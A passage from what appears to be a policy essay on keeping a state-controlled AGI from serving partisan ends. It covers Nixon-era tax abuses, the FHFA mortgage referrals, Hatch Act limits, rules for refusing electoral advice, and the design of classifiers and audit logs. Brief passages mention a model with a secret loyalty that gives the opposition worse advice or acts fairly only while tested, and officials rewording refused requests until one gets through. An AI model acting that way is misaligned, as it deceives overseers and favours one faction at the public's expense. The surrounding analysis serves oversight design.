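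Other requests succeeded. In March 1970 a White House lawyer obtained an IRS report on Gerald Wallace, whose brother George had run for president in 1968 and might run again. He gave it to Haldeman, who had assured him that the president wanted it. Three weeks later the columnist Jack Anderson published details of the case. Time reported that the apparent aim was to hurt George Wallace's campaign for governor and so keep him out of the 1972 presidential race. Anderson wrote that the tax investigation had begun under the previous president, so it may well have been proper. The abuse was passing a confidential report to the president's political staff and then to a newspaper.

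The White House also asked the FBI for "name checks" on critics. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, explained that a name check was only a search of existing files. It could be especially damaging because the FBI passed on old allegations without verifying them. Name checks are probably the closest precedent for an AGI, which could search everything the state already holds on a person without opening an investigation.

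The "Responsiveness Program" of 1972 used money instead of information. The Harvard Crimson reported that Frederick Malek, a White House personnel aide, described his plans to Haldeman in a memo of 23 December 1971, under the heading "Politicizing the Executive Branch". Federal departments were to provide political favours and punish opponents. Senator Sam Ervin, who chaired the Watergate committee, wrote in the *Final Report of the Senate Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities* (1974) that Nixon's aides treated departments as "political playthings" and tried to steer contracts, grants and loans to get the president re-elected.

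Malek wanted no written instructions from the White House to the departments, and wanted any other documents to suggest that department heads had started the programme themselves. A log of requests to an AGI could mislead auditors in the same way if it recorded whose account sent a request but not who had asked for it.

Much of the effort against individuals failed because officials resisted. Randolph Thrower, the IRS commissioner before Walters, resigned in January 1971 after trying and failing to see Nixon about political influence on the IRS. Dean complained that the White House had been "unable to stimulate audits of persons who should be audited", according to Tax Notes. The House Judiciary Committee nevertheless treated the attempts as grounds for impeachment. The Christian Science Monitor quotes a September 1971 tape on which Nixon asks about potential Democratic rivals, "Are we going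 after their tax returns?" An AGI that carried out any request that looked lawful would have given Nixon what Thrower, Walters and Shultz refused him.

### The mortgage referrals since 2025

A recent American case is much harder to judge because the facts are still in dispute. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from lenders. Its director, Bill Pulte, is an ally of President Trump and chairs both companies. He has referred four prominent people to the Justice Department for alleged mortgage fraud. Mortgage Professional America's *Watchdog opens investigation into FHFA’s Pulte* lists them as New York Attorney General Letitia James, Senator Adam Schiff, Representative Eric Swalwell and Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve.

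Eight Democratic senators asked GAO to investigate in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to GAO re FHFA Mortgage Fraud Investigations* (2025). The letter alleges that Pulte's public accusations appear to have targeted only prominent Democrats and officials whom Trump had threatened. It adds that Pulte was reportedly in contact with Trump about the cases.

Pulte has repeatedly called his investigations nonpartisan. He described the Cook referral as part of a continuing crackdown on mortgage fraud, according to Inman's *Pulte Dismisses Claims He is 'Weaponizing' Mortgage Fraud* (2025). There is some support for this, as FHFA had barred 51 people from working with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2026 by September, more than in any earlier calendar year (Martinez, 2026, *Pulte, FHFA fraud crackdown heightens counterparty vetting risks*). However, ProPublica found that three members of Trump's cabinet also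 had multiple mortgages, according to the Senate Banking Committee.

Neither figure is strong evidence, because people who do business with the two companies are a different group from politicians with home loans, and having several mortgages is not fraud. A better comparison would take every borrower whose file showed the same discrepancy and count how many FHFA referred.

How Pulte got the records is also in dispute. He said he had received a "tip" but did not elaborate. Fannie Mae's ethics and investigation units looked into whether he had obtained mortgage records improperly, after complaints that senior officials had told staff to open the files (The Real Deal, *Congressional watchdog investigating Bill Pulte*, 2025). FHFA's acting inspector general, Joe Allen, passed the matter to federal prosecutors. James's lawyers, citing Reuters, say Pulte then fired Allen (Inman, *GAO Will Look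 Into Claims Pulte has Weaponized Fannie and Freddie*, 2025). An FHFA spokesperson said the anonymous sources for a Wall Street Journal story about the affair were "completely fabricating false and defamatory claims" (Walter-Warner, *Fired Fannie Mae investigators probed Pulte's fraud push*, 2025).

Only the case against James has produced court decisions. Inman's *Pulte's Role In Mortgage Fraud Indictment Under Scrutiny* (2025) reports that prosecutors obtained an indictment over a property that Pulte had not mentioned in his first referral, and that some Justice Department lawyers reportedly doubted the evidence. Talking Points Memo's *LOL* recounts that a judge dismissed the indictment because the government had unlawfully appointed the chief prosecutor, and that a grand jury later refused to indict James again. The judge's ruling did not concern Pulte's motives. The grand jury's refusal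 suggests that the evidence was weak, but an honest investigator can also bring a weak case. Prosecutors had charged neither Schiff nor Cook by November 2025, and both deny the accusations.

GAO confirmed in December 2025 that it had accepted the senators' request, as Axios' *Trump ally Pulte under investigation by congressional watchdog* (2025) reported. It planned to start work the following April, according to National Mortgage News' *GAO to investigate FHFA's Pulte over mortgage fraud claims*. It does not appear to have published findings yet.

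Around the start of October 2026, Pulte said that FHFA would slash its inspector general's budget, and Senate Democrats demanded that he testify (Williams (2026), *In oversight preview, Dems demand FHFA's Pulte testify*). A senior official in the inspector general's office said the cuts would force large layoffs and essentially end its enforcement work (Martinez (2026), *FHFA OIG says budget cuts will eliminate criminal probes*). A month later, the office accused FHFA of "unprecedented" obstruction (Kingsley and Baynes (2026), *FHFA watchdog accuses Pulte of ‘unprecedented’ obstruction*). Whatever the truth about the referrals, a body that audits an AGI should not depend for its budget on the agency that uses it.

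### Signs of a partisan inquiry

Five features help distinguish an official inquiry from opposition research. The table compares the McGovern list, the Wallace tax report and the mortgage referrals.

| Feature | McGovern list | Wallace tax report | Mortgage referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| How officials chose the person | By support for a rival candidate | The IRS had a case open, and the White House asked for it | Disputed, with an unexplained tip |
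| Lawful purpose beforehand | None apparent | Yes, a tax investigation | Yes in general, but disputed in these cases |
| Comparable people examined | No sign of it | Unknown | Disputed |
| Data used | Confidential tax records | Confidential tax records | Property records and, allegedly, improperly obtained loan files |
| Who received the result | Nobody, because the IRS refused | White House staff, then a columnist | The Justice Department and the public |

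How officials choose whom to investigate is usually the best evidence of their purpose. If they use a list of a rival's donors as their list of suspected tax cheats, there is no innocent explanation. A tip can justify an investigation, but a reviewer needs to be able to see the tip, or at least confirm that it came before the search.

A general lawful purpose is weaker evidence, because almost every agency has one. A housing regulator such as FHFA has good reason to care about mortgage fraud, but its powers are limited. *FHFA requests power to pursue fraud more directly* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that the agency asked Congress for wider enforcement and referral powers in June 2026. An AGI should therefore check what the agency may do about a particular person, as well as whether the subject falls within the agency's field.

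Who receives information matters even when every earlier step was proper, as the Wallace report shows. Publishing a suspicion can also serve as opposition research, even without a conviction. The Watergate Special Prosecution Force thought it would be "irresponsible and unethical" for a prosecutor to publish a report suggesting that someone had committed a crime without charging that person, who would have no effective way to respond. The same restraint would suit an AGI, which could send evidence of an offence to investigators but should not help an official announce it.

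### Request E

Request (E) is for a file on a senator who is blocking a treaty and may run for president. Whether the AGI should prepare it depends on what goes into the file and who will read it.

| Content | For the treaty negotiator | For the party chairman |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on treaties and related laws | Prepare | Refuse |
| Public statements about the treaty | Prepare | Refuse |
| Finances | Only published interests that the treaty would affect | Refuse |
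| Family | Refuse | Refuse |

The negotiator needs to know what the senator objects to in the treaty and what changes might win her vote. Her votes and speeches on the subject are the obvious sources. Her speeches on abortion or crime are just as public but would not help. The wording of the request can matter too. Asking which clauses she has criticised helps prepare for the negotiation, while asking where she has contradicted herself is more likely to produce material for an advertisement.

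Her finances are harder to judge. The negotiator can reasonably want to know whether she has declared shares in a company that the treaty would regulate, but her tax returns or unpaid debts would mainly give him a way to pressure her. An ethics body, rather than the negotiator, should examine any real conflict of interest involving a relative, such as a husband who lobbies for the other country.

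The AGI should give the chairman nothing, even from public sources, because it would be doing a party researcher's job with public resources. He can have his own staff or a commercial model collect the voting records. If the government offers everyone a search of those records, he can use it like any other citizen.

The table omits the most likely recipient, the president. A president is in charge of the treaty and may also face the senator in the next election, so the AGI cannot tell from his role whether he wants the file for official or campaign use. It would have to rely on the file's content instead, and include only material about the treaty. This would also limit the damage if the negotiator forwarded his copy to the chairman, since a summary of objections to a treaty is not much use in a campaign.

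### The substitution test

One way to detect a partisan inquiry is to ask whether the official would order the same inquiry into an ally in the same position. If a senator from the president's own party were blocking a treaty, the negotiator would still want her voting record, but he would probably not ask for her husband's bank statements. The test doesn't require a theory of what counts as partisan, and an AGI could apply it by reconsidering the request with the parties swapped.

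A test of whether an official treats allies and opponents alike should use an ally whom the official has no wish to weaken. According to Talking Points Memo, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that Pulte had also examined the mortgages of Todd Blanche, now Trump's attorney general. Pulte denies it. Some officials told the Journal they believed he was trying to undermine Blanche and push him to pursue the mortgage cases faster. If they are right, the search doesn't show that Pulte treated both sides alike, because targeting a rival within the same party is still partisan if it serves a faction.

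The test fails when only opponents hold the relevant position, because there is no ally to compare. This happens when every senator blocking the treaty belongs to the opposition, or when the inquiry is into the leader of the opposition. An auditor could look at what the ministry did under an earlier government, or when its own side last blocked something, but there may be no such case. The AGI can imagine one, but this is weak evidence because the official who made the request will always say he would have treated an ally the same way.

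Officials can also design an inquiry to pass the test. They could open a token investigation of one ally and never finish it, or choose an offence that opponents commit more often, much as a ministry could choose voters by age instead of party.

The target of an inquiry that fails the test may still be guilty. A senator who has taken bribes should face prosecution even if the tip came from an enemy. The AGI should pass such evidence to an independent prosecutor, who can decide whether it justifies a charge and check whether similar cases have led to one. Otherwise a rule against partisan inquiries would give opposition politicians an immunity that nobody else has.

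### When searching everyone is cheap

Investigators have limited time, so they usually need some reason to look at one person before another. Finding a real offence is modest evidence that they had a reason. An AGI could search all the state's records on any number of people, and it would find real offences no matter whom officials told it to investigate.

Suppose the AGI checks 20 kinds of record, such as tax returns, loan applications and travel claims. Suppose also that each kind contains a punishable error for 3 percent of people, independently of the others. The chance that a person has at least one such error is

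1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

If Dean had been able to run this search on his 579 names, he would have found something to use against about 264 of them. The 3 percent figure is an assumption, and the same people tend to make several errors, which would lower the total. Even if every finding were true, a search of 579 Nixon donors might have found just as many. A conviction would show that the person had broken the law, but not why the government had investigated them.

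Reviewers would need to know everyone the AGI investigated, including the people on whom it found nothing, and the reason for each investigation, recorded before it began. Without these records, a government could investigate only its opponents and publish only the investigations that found something, and each case would look like ordinary law enforcement.

An AGI could also make law enforcement fairer. A housing regulator could use it to apply one published test to every loan and rank the results by seriousness, without looking at names. This would answer a charge of bias better than an unexplained tip would. However, the regulator would be searching the records of millions of people it had no reason to suspect, and officials would still choose which offence to look for. Other agencies would also be tempted to use the combined records. At a hearing in the 1970s, the Church Committee described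 tax data as "irresistibly tantalizing" to them, particularly to the FBI, which had used the data to disrupt political activists.

A reasonable compromise is to require approval from a judge or an independent prosecutor before the AGI opens any confidential record in a search that names a politician. Such requests should be rare enough for people to review each one. Party representatives would be worse approvers, because they could use a veto to protect their own side. Public votes and speeches would not need approval, so the negotiator could still get his file on the treaty the same day.

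## Political advice to people in office

A negotiator's file on a senator can be limited to information relevant to the treaty, but advice to a president on what voters want has no such natural limit. People expect elected leaders to care about public opinion. A president who drops a tax because most people hate it may be doing his job, trying to get re-elected, or both, and he needs the same advice in each case.

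This makes political advice the hardest of these notions to define. Unlike the public statements in the German neutrality cases, it usually stays between the adviser and the leader, and often its only trace is a decision the leader could have reached without the advice.

*Political advice* is advice on how people will react to a decision. It becomes *electoral advice* when it predicts votes or seats for a party or candidate, or suggests how to win more of them.

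### The president and senior officials

American law mostly avoids the problem by exempting the people who most want such advice. *Time to Close the Hatch Act's Escape Hatch* (Dellinger, 2024) explains that only the president and vice president are wholly exempt from the Hatch Act's bans. The Act also relaxes its ban on political activity while on duty for some senior people whose work continues outside normal hours, namely staff paid from the budget of the Executive Office of the President and Senate-confirmed appointees who make national policy. They may do political work in the office during the day if the Treasury does not bear the cost, but they may not use their official authority to affect an election.

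There is a sensible reason for this, since a chief of staff has no clear end to the working day and a president is still a party leader while at work. But junior staff are treated very differently. In August 2026 the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) brought charges against a Department of Veterans Affairs employee who had run for a state legislature. According to the agency's *OSC Files Disciplinary Action Complaints Against Two Federal Employees* (2026), the employee used government-licensed Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to help make flyers and do other work for five campaigns. A president could ask a far stronger system for an entire national campaign plan without breaking the Act.

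Enforcement is also weak for senior staff who are not exempt. CREW's *Under temporary leadership, OSC reverses progress on Hatch Act* says that presidents of both parties have almost never gone beyond counselling the offender. OSC recommended removing the White House adviser Kellyanne Conway, its first such recommendation for a White House staffer, but she kept her job. A limit on political advice to a president therefore cannot depend on the president to enforce it.

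### Dividing the cost of mixed trips

Senior officials often combine government business with campaigning on one trip, and a federal regulation divides the bill by time. The version on the legal reference site FindLaw gives the formula:

political share = time in political activity ÷ (time in official activity + time in political activity)

When a trip mixes official and political business, the campaign pays a share of what a wholly political trip would have cost it, based on the time spent on politics. If a secretary spends six hours in official meetings and two at a rally, and a wholly political trip would have cost the campaign $8,000, it pays a quarter, or $2,000. Expenses that belong only to the rally count as wholly political, according to the text on CustomsMobile. Under the 2005 edition of the Office of Personnel Management regulations, an incidental share of less than about 3 percent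 can be ignored.

Under the formula, a campaign would owe almost nothing for an AGI's help, even though one good answer about where to campaign might be worth millions of dollars to the party. Suppose the president's office spends $10,000 a day on computing and 2 percent of the use concerns his re-election. His campaign would owe $200 a day, or nothing if the 3 percent rule applied. The regulation also excludes costs that the government would have had anyway, such as an official's salary and the value of her office. A government could argue that this exclusion covers an AGI it already runs all day.

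Travel costs can be fairly split between official and political work by time, because nobody can attend a rally and an official meeting at once. But if an AGI tells the president which budget people prefer, he can use the whole answer both to govern and to campaign, so its cost can't be split the same way. Charging a consultant's fee instead of the computing cost would be fairer to taxpayers, but rivals still could not buy the same help. A rule for an AGI should therefore not copy the exception that allows political work when the Treasury does not pay for it.

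### The Office of Political Affairs

For decades, presidents had a White House office for political advice, the Office of Political Affairs. In January 2011, the Office of Special Counsel published an investigation into what that office and other officials under President George W. Bush had done before the 2006 midterm elections. The investigation found numerous violations of the Hatch Act. Many involved political briefings in which Political Affairs staff took part, and others involved travel by senior officials.

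According to Raw Story's *Trump pits Cabinet members against one other for secret points* (2026), the report found that the White House's tracking of officials' visits led to a "friendly competition" between its liaisons in the departments. OSC considered this part of the electioneering that the Act forbids.

Some of the classifications were disputed. OSC maintained that two events held on 1 and 2 November 2006, less than a week before the vote, were political and that the Treasury should have been reimbursed. One was at a facility in Albuquerque and the other was a roundtable. Officials had treated both as government business, and Mike Johanns, a former agriculture secretary, objected to OSC's view.

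A former White House lawyer argued in the National Review (2011) that the office had worked much the same way since President Carter set it up, and that OSC did not understand what working in the White House is like. He also found it curious that the report came out within days of President Obama announcing he was closing the office. The office's long history suggests that presidents of both parties wanted political advisers close by, but it does not show that the office's work was lawful. OSC replaced three of the report's chapters that October with new guidance on travel and briefings, so the report is a better record of what happened in 2006 than of the current rules.

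The briefings are most relevant to an AGI. A president's political adviser can know which seats are close without much effect on how a department awards grants, but the danger grows when the people awarding the grants also know. If one AGI served both the president's political staff and the departments, and retained what it learned from each, electoral information could affect thousands of administrative decisions even if nobody held a briefing.

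### Cabinet members in the 2026 midterms

Cabinet travel became an issue again before the midterms of November 2026. Raw Story, retelling a report in The Atlantic, described an unofficial "Cabinet Travel Competition" that encouraged secretaries to appear in competitive districts and states. There were rumours that the winner would have dinner with the president, though several White House officials insisted the only prize was bragging rights. The White House had to approve each trip and had told the contestants to obey the rules on partisan politics.

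The Atlantic counted 46 visits to Texas, 42 to Pennsylvania and 40 to New York. These totals are weak evidence by themselves, because all three states have large populations and a secretary would have official reasons to visit them. A contest that rewards visits to competitive districts is much better evidence, whatever business the secretaries did there.

Many officials also campaigned openly. On 13 October, three of them joined President Trump at a rally in Alaska for Senator Dan Sullivan. One of them, Federal Communications Commission chair Brendan Carr, said he was speaking in his "personal capacity", but he talked about the commission's work in Alaska shortly after Trump had announced its coming vote on $162 million for broadband there. Democracy Defenders Fund's *Trump Administration Officials Who Spoke at Alaska Campaign Rally* (2026) announced a complaint to OSC. OSC has long advised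 cabinet officials to avoid discussing their agencies' work when they campaign in a personal capacity.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar claim at a fundraiser in Iowa in August. The Steady State and Ellison (2026), in *According to the Lawyers*, report that he had arrived in the state on a military jet and told the crowd that his morning had begun "literally in the Oval Office". In October he appeared with a Republican congressman in Wisconsin during a Pentagon tour about defence manufacturing, as Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Officials Are Hitting the Campaign Trail. Are They Allowed To?*

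By late October, at least nine of the 15 cabinet secretaries faced formal accusations, according to a New York Times count quoted in Political Wire's *Cabinet Officials on the Campaign Trail* (2026). These are only accusations, often from advocacy groups, and the law lets cabinet members campaign. In an earlier case, the Office of Special Counsel found violations by 13 senior officials of the first Trump administration, some of them at the 2020 Republican convention. But its *OSC Issues Hatch Act Report Documenting Violations* (2021) also notes that the Act as written does not forbid political events at the White House.

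The claim to be acting in a "personal capacity" would be even less convincing from an AGI. A government could give its system a party mode, with a separate login and a bill sent to the party. But unless the party mode were a separate copy without access to government data, it would draw on everything the system knew from its official work, as Carr drew on what he knew from his. The AGI could also repeat the travel contest less visibly. If the White House let it use electoral data to schedule official visits, it could find a genuine public reason for every stop and still send the cabinet only where votes were close.

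### Career officials and special advisers

The United Kingdom gives these roles to different people. Its Civil Service Code requires career officials to serve the elected government as well as they can, whatever its party. They must also act in a way that would let them earn the same confidence from a future government. A career official may therefore work hard on a Labour minister's tax reform and, after an election, work just as hard to help a Conservative minister repeal it.

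Special advisers give ministers the political advice that career officials cannot. They are temporary civil servants whom ministers choose personally, and they leave when the minister does. They do not have to be impartial, so they may tell a minister how the party will react to a reform. But they may not use official resources for party political activity, and they have to give up their posts to work on a general election campaign. Writing a re-election plan is therefore not part of the public job of either special advisers or career officials.

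An AGI should resemble a career official rather than a special adviser, because it will probably still be there after the government changes, with records of what it did for the previous one. Britain has somewhat more than a hundred special advisers in a civil service of around half a million, and their small number limits how much partisan work the public pays for. An AGI acting as a special adviser could exceed that limit by doing the work of thousands.

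The Code's concern for future governments also suggests a practical test, which is whether the leader of the opposition would still be willing to use the system after winning an election and reading its log. She would object to an analysis of how to take her party's seats, but not to a candid warning to her predecessor that a budget was unpopular. The test is less useful where the opposition has no realistic chance of winning, and an opposition leader might also object to good official work only because it had helped her rival. An independent reviewer would have to judge what a reasonable opposition leader would accept.

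A system that is impartial in this way can still be useful to politicians. Good civil servants understand politics and warn ministers about trouble. Similarly, the AGI could tell a president that a budget will anger pensioners and explain why. It would leave advisers paid by his party to assess how the budget would affect his majority.

### Request F

Request (F) is to predict which of two lawful budgets will be more popular in marginal districts. This falls between an ordinary question about public opinion and a forecast of seats, so it helps to change the question one step at a time.

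| Question to the AGI | Use in governing | Response |
|---|---|---|
| How many people support each budget? | Shows whether the public would accept it | Answer |
| Which groups lose most, and what do they object to? | Helps the government correct bad effects | Answer |
| What changes would win over undecided legislators? | Helps the budget pass | Answer |
| Which budget is more popular in marginal districts? | Very little | Refuse |
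| How many seats would each budget win for the governing party? | None | Refuse |
| How should the budget change to win the most seats? | None | Refuse |

A question becomes prohibited when it sorts citizens by how useful their votes are. Suppose 54 percent of the country supports Budget 1 and 50 percent supports Budget 2, but in marginal districts the figures are 47 and 52 percent. A president who follows national opinion would choose Budget 1, while one who follows the marginal districts would choose Budget 2, which fewer people want. If the marginal districts also preferred Budget 1, their figures would not change the president's choice. The answer to request (F) is therefore either unnecessary or misleading for a president who simply wants to follow public opinion.

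A government certain to leave office would still want to know whether people would accept the budget and who would suffer from it, but it would use information about marginal districts only to help its party.

A serious objection to refusing to give electoral advice is that elections are meant to make leaders worry about votes, and an adviser who may not mention votes could leave a president badly informed. He might lose his majority over a budget and then be unable to pass the rest of a programme that people had voted for. But he can already see most of that danger in national opinion, and his party can pay for a forecast of seats.

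Canada applies a similar limit to government opinion research. Contractors must certify that their reports contain nothing on voting intentions, party preferences, parties' standing with the electorate, or the performance of a party or its leaders. The same limit would rule out the last two questions in the table. It might not rule out request (F), which is about budgets and doesn't mention a party, so a rule for an AGI should also forbid grouping people by how closely contested their district is.

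An official could get round that by asking for the figures in every district and picking out the marginal ones herself. The AGI could make this harder by breaking opinion down by region, age or income instead of by electoral district, since few policy decisions need district figures. When a decision does need them, the government could publish them. Canadian departments already have to make their opinion research public within about six months. When an election is close, an AGI's figures should come out much sooner, because a rival gains nothing from them after the vote.

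### A ban or equal access

One remedy is to forbid the state's AGI to give electoral advice to anyone, and the other is to have it give every party the same advice. The second would follow Forethought's recommendation to share powerful capabilities, including strategic planning, with several independent stakeholders.

A ban also treats the parties equally, because none of them gets electoral help from the system. Equal treatment is much easier to check under a ban than under equal access, because a single seat forecast in the log is a violation. With equal access, an auditor has to compare the many forecasts in the log and decide whether one party's were better.

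The main objection to a ban is that leaders will get political advice elsewhere. Much of that would be welcome, because if a president's party pays for a commercial model that its rivals can also buy, the public is no longer funding his campaign. The harm comes when leaders use the private model for official business too. Under President George W. Bush, White House aides had email accounts from the Republican National Committee, which kept political messages off government systems. A House committee found in 2007 that aides had also used these accounts for official business and that the party had not preserved many of the messages. A president who got used to a private AI adviser might likewise consult it on confidential decisions, and no public auditor could read the log. The best protection is to let the official system answer every legitimate question about public opinion, so that leaders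 need the private one only for campaigning.

A president might also order the ban removed. Forethought notes that leaders cannot unilaterally remove some safeguards, including terms of service that a company enforces technically. A refusal built into the model would therefore bind even a president, who is exempt from the Hatch Act, at least while someone outside his control maintained the refusal.

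Equal access would give a president less reason to cheat, because he could use the state's AGI openly, and it would let the opposition use the system to anticipate and answer his strategy. Equal access would also protect rivals if the AGI were far better than anything they could buy, since even the permitted advice on public opinion would then help the incumbent a great deal. There is a modest precedent in Britain, where opposition parties have been able to hold confidential talks with senior civil servants before general elections since the 1960s, although the officials mostly listen and do not advise on strategy.

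But parity is hard to verify. Two parties could have the same model while one ran a thousand times as many copies. Forethought also warns that an AI system could have a secret loyalty that tests fail to find. Such a system could give the opposition sensible but slightly worse advice.

An auditor could test whether the system gives the governing party better advice by sending the same request from accounts of both parties, with the names swapped, and having experts pick the better answer without knowing which party received it. With 400 pairs and no bias, the governing party's answer should usually win between 180 and 220 times. If its answer were better 60 percent of the time, it would win about 240 times and the bias would be obvious. If its answer were better only 52 percent of the time, it would win about 208 times, which is within the range expected by chance. Detecting a bias that small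 reliably would take about 5,000 pairs. The audit could also miss bias if the system recognised the test and behaved fairly only while the test lasted.

Somebody would also have to decide who gets access. If only parties with seats in the legislature qualify, the system protects them against newcomers. Someone challenging a president for their party's nomination would get no access unless the rule covered candidates as well as parties. And voters might not benefit from a contest in which the state gave every side the best available strategic advice.

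A ban is the better rule for electoral advice, while equal access suits work that helps parties make policy. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office, for example, estimates the cost of proposals for members of any party. An AGI could do the same for an opposition's tax plan, under a law that kept the request confidential from the government. Equal access to electoral advice would still be useful as a remedy. If an auditor found during a campaign that the president had used the system for his re-election, rival candidates could get the same analysis at once. This would help them more than a penalty after the vote.

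## Writing a prohibition that an AI system can apply

Refusing electoral advice, like the other limits proposed so far, works only if the system can recognise the requests it should refuse. It would have to classify each request as it arrived, often from a few lines of text. Facebook has tried to classify political advertisements in a similar way, with poor results.

### How well software recognises political content

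Facebook requires advertisers in many countries to declare ads about social issues, elections or politics. It uses software, with some human reviewers, to look for ads that advertisers should have declared but didn't. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook’s Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, checked how well this worked between July 2020 and February 2021. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages that had run at least one political ad, and examined the undeclared ones.

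| Undeclared ads | Facebook marked as political | Facebook missed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 32,487 | 116,963 |
| Not political | 40,191 | Does not apply |

When Facebook marked one of these ads as political, it was right about 45 percent of the time. It caught only 22 percent of the political ads it should have.

These figures probably make the whole system look worse than it was, because they leave out ads that Facebook stopped before they ran. Facebook said it rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the US before the election. The researchers also estimated the number of wrong detections from a sample of 300 American ads. The software is also old, and a current language model would be unlikely to make some of its mistakes. For example, it wrongly marked as political a Las Vegas Ford dealer's ad that began "Shopping for a new car?", according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's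 *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook*.

Even with a better model, people would disagree about which ads are political. Three of the researchers labelled the 300 detected ads, following Facebook's definition as closely as they could, and could not agree on 69 of them. Most of these were about social issues, and it was unclear whether they were trying to influence opinion. Others mentioned politics only incidentally, such as a house listing with a candidate's sign visible in the yard. The 45 percent figure counts the disputed ads as correct detections. The researchers agreed that an ad was political in only 65 cases, or 22 percent.

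People would probably disagree more often about requests to a government's AGI, because so many of them concern public policy. Before adopting a rule, drafters could measure this disagreement by asking people from different parties which of several hundred sample requests the rule would prohibit. If they disagree about a fifth of the requests, the wording needs more work, however good the model is.

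The audit also suggests that it helps to know who is asking. Facebook's policy required candidates and parties to declare all their ads, whatever the content. The 116,963 missed ads all came from clearly political pages, so Facebook could have caught them by identifying the advertiser. An AGI should also consider an official's role, since a request for opinion figures means something different coming from a tax office than from the president's political director. On clearly political pages, Facebook's miss rate was up to 53 times higher in some countries than in the United States. A government should therefore test an AGI in its own language and party system before relying on it.

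*SpecEval* (2025) tested whether language models follow written rules. It audited 16 models from six developers, mostly against their own developers' specifications. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the percentage matters little now. The result is still a reason to test a political rule separately, because a model can score well on average and poorly on that rule.

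### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose officials send a state-controlled AGI 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are partisan. A classifier catches 95 percent of the partisan requests and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It would then flag:

- 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 partisan requests
- 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980 legitimate requests

Only 950 of the 20,930 flags, about 4.5 percent, would be correct. This classifier is far more accurate than Facebook's was, but legitimate requests outnumber partisan ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. The table shows how far the error rate would have to fall.

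| Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 90% |

The number of partisan requests is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If there were 10,000 a day instead of 1,000, about 32 percent of the original classifier's flags would be correct. The share of wrong flags would therefore be highest in a government where partisan requests were rare.

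If the AGI refused every flagged request, it would stop nearly 20,000 pieces of ordinary work a day, which would give officials a good argument for switching the rule off. Forethought describes writing specifications for government use as hard for this reason, since the models need meaningful limits but should not refuse too much. An official who is refused also learns that the wording did not work and can try another. If each new wording had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried ten versions would succeed about 40 percent of the time.

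Sending every flag to human reviewers would avoid the wrongful refusals, but at five minutes each, 20,930 requests would take about 1,740 hours a day, or roughly 250 people working seven hours each. A second AI system could check the flags first. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 900 partisan and 400 legitimate requests would remain flagged, which 16 people could review. Assuming unrelated mistakes is generous, because systems trained on similar text often fail on the same cases, so the second system should at least come from a different developer.

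The response should therefore depend on how clear the violation is and whether anyone can undo the harm:

- The AGI should refuse when the request itself plainly breaks the rule, such as a request to forecast the governing party's seats.
- It should hold a doubtful request if carrying it out would be irreversible, such as sending a letter to a million homes.
- It should carry out other doubtful requests and record them for later review.

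Holding a mass mailing for a day usually does little harm, whereas holding a request about hospital staffing could do a lot.

Later review also catches misuse that no single request reveals. Forethought recommends that reviewers look for patterns across many sessions and compare them with the user's role and duties. Its later post proposes that the US government log its use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. AI companies already combine refusal with monitoring. During the 2026 midterms, OpenAI ran an election "war room" to watch for uses that broke its terms (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*).

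### Rules that AI developers have written

OpenAI has written rules about politics for both its models and its customers. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, which sets the rules for its models, forbade content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". The model was supposed to refuse to write a letter that played on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, but it could write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the audience was broad. The rule had "root" authority, the highest level, so no customer or user could override it.

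The same edition dealt with users who lie about themselves. If a user described his age and family and asked the model to change his vote, the model was to give him relevant information and general arguments, but not persuasion tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could get a tailored argument by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A state-controlled AGI could treat officials' explanations the same way and give only help that would be acceptable even if they were false.

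Another default in that edition was for the model to keep a developer's instructions private unless the developer marked them as shareable. A ministry would have to change this default for its chatbot to describe its instructions truthfully, and the law should require that change. Forethought also argues that people should always be able to read the specification of a model they deal with.

OpenAI replaced the 2025 edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new edition as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the "red-line principles" did not change. One of them commits OpenAI not to let its models be used for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". The red lines apply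 to all deployments, with no exception for governments. But a governing party could run an honest re-election campaign at public expense without manipulating anyone or discouraging anyone from voting.

The rules for customers go further on campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids anyone to use its services for campaign messages at scale, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers direct and implied advocacy, public-facing campaign chatbots, and deciding which individuals should receive which message. Campaigns may still use the services for internal memos, research, poll summaries, and speeches that a person will deliver.

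| Request from a president's office | Model specification of 2025 | Campaigning restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| A re-election speech for the president to give | Allowed | Allowed |
| A million identical campaign emails | Allowed by the rule on targeting | Forbidden |
| Campaign letters tailored to young voters' fears | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A private memo on campaign strategy | Allowed, if it targets no particular group | Allowed |

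These rules make sense for a product that every party can buy. OpenAI says its limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, and a private strategy memo does not expose the public to mass messaging. When the customer is a government, such a memo is among the worst uses, because it uses public resources and no rival can get the same help. A government contract that copied a company's rules would therefore omit much of what it should forbid.

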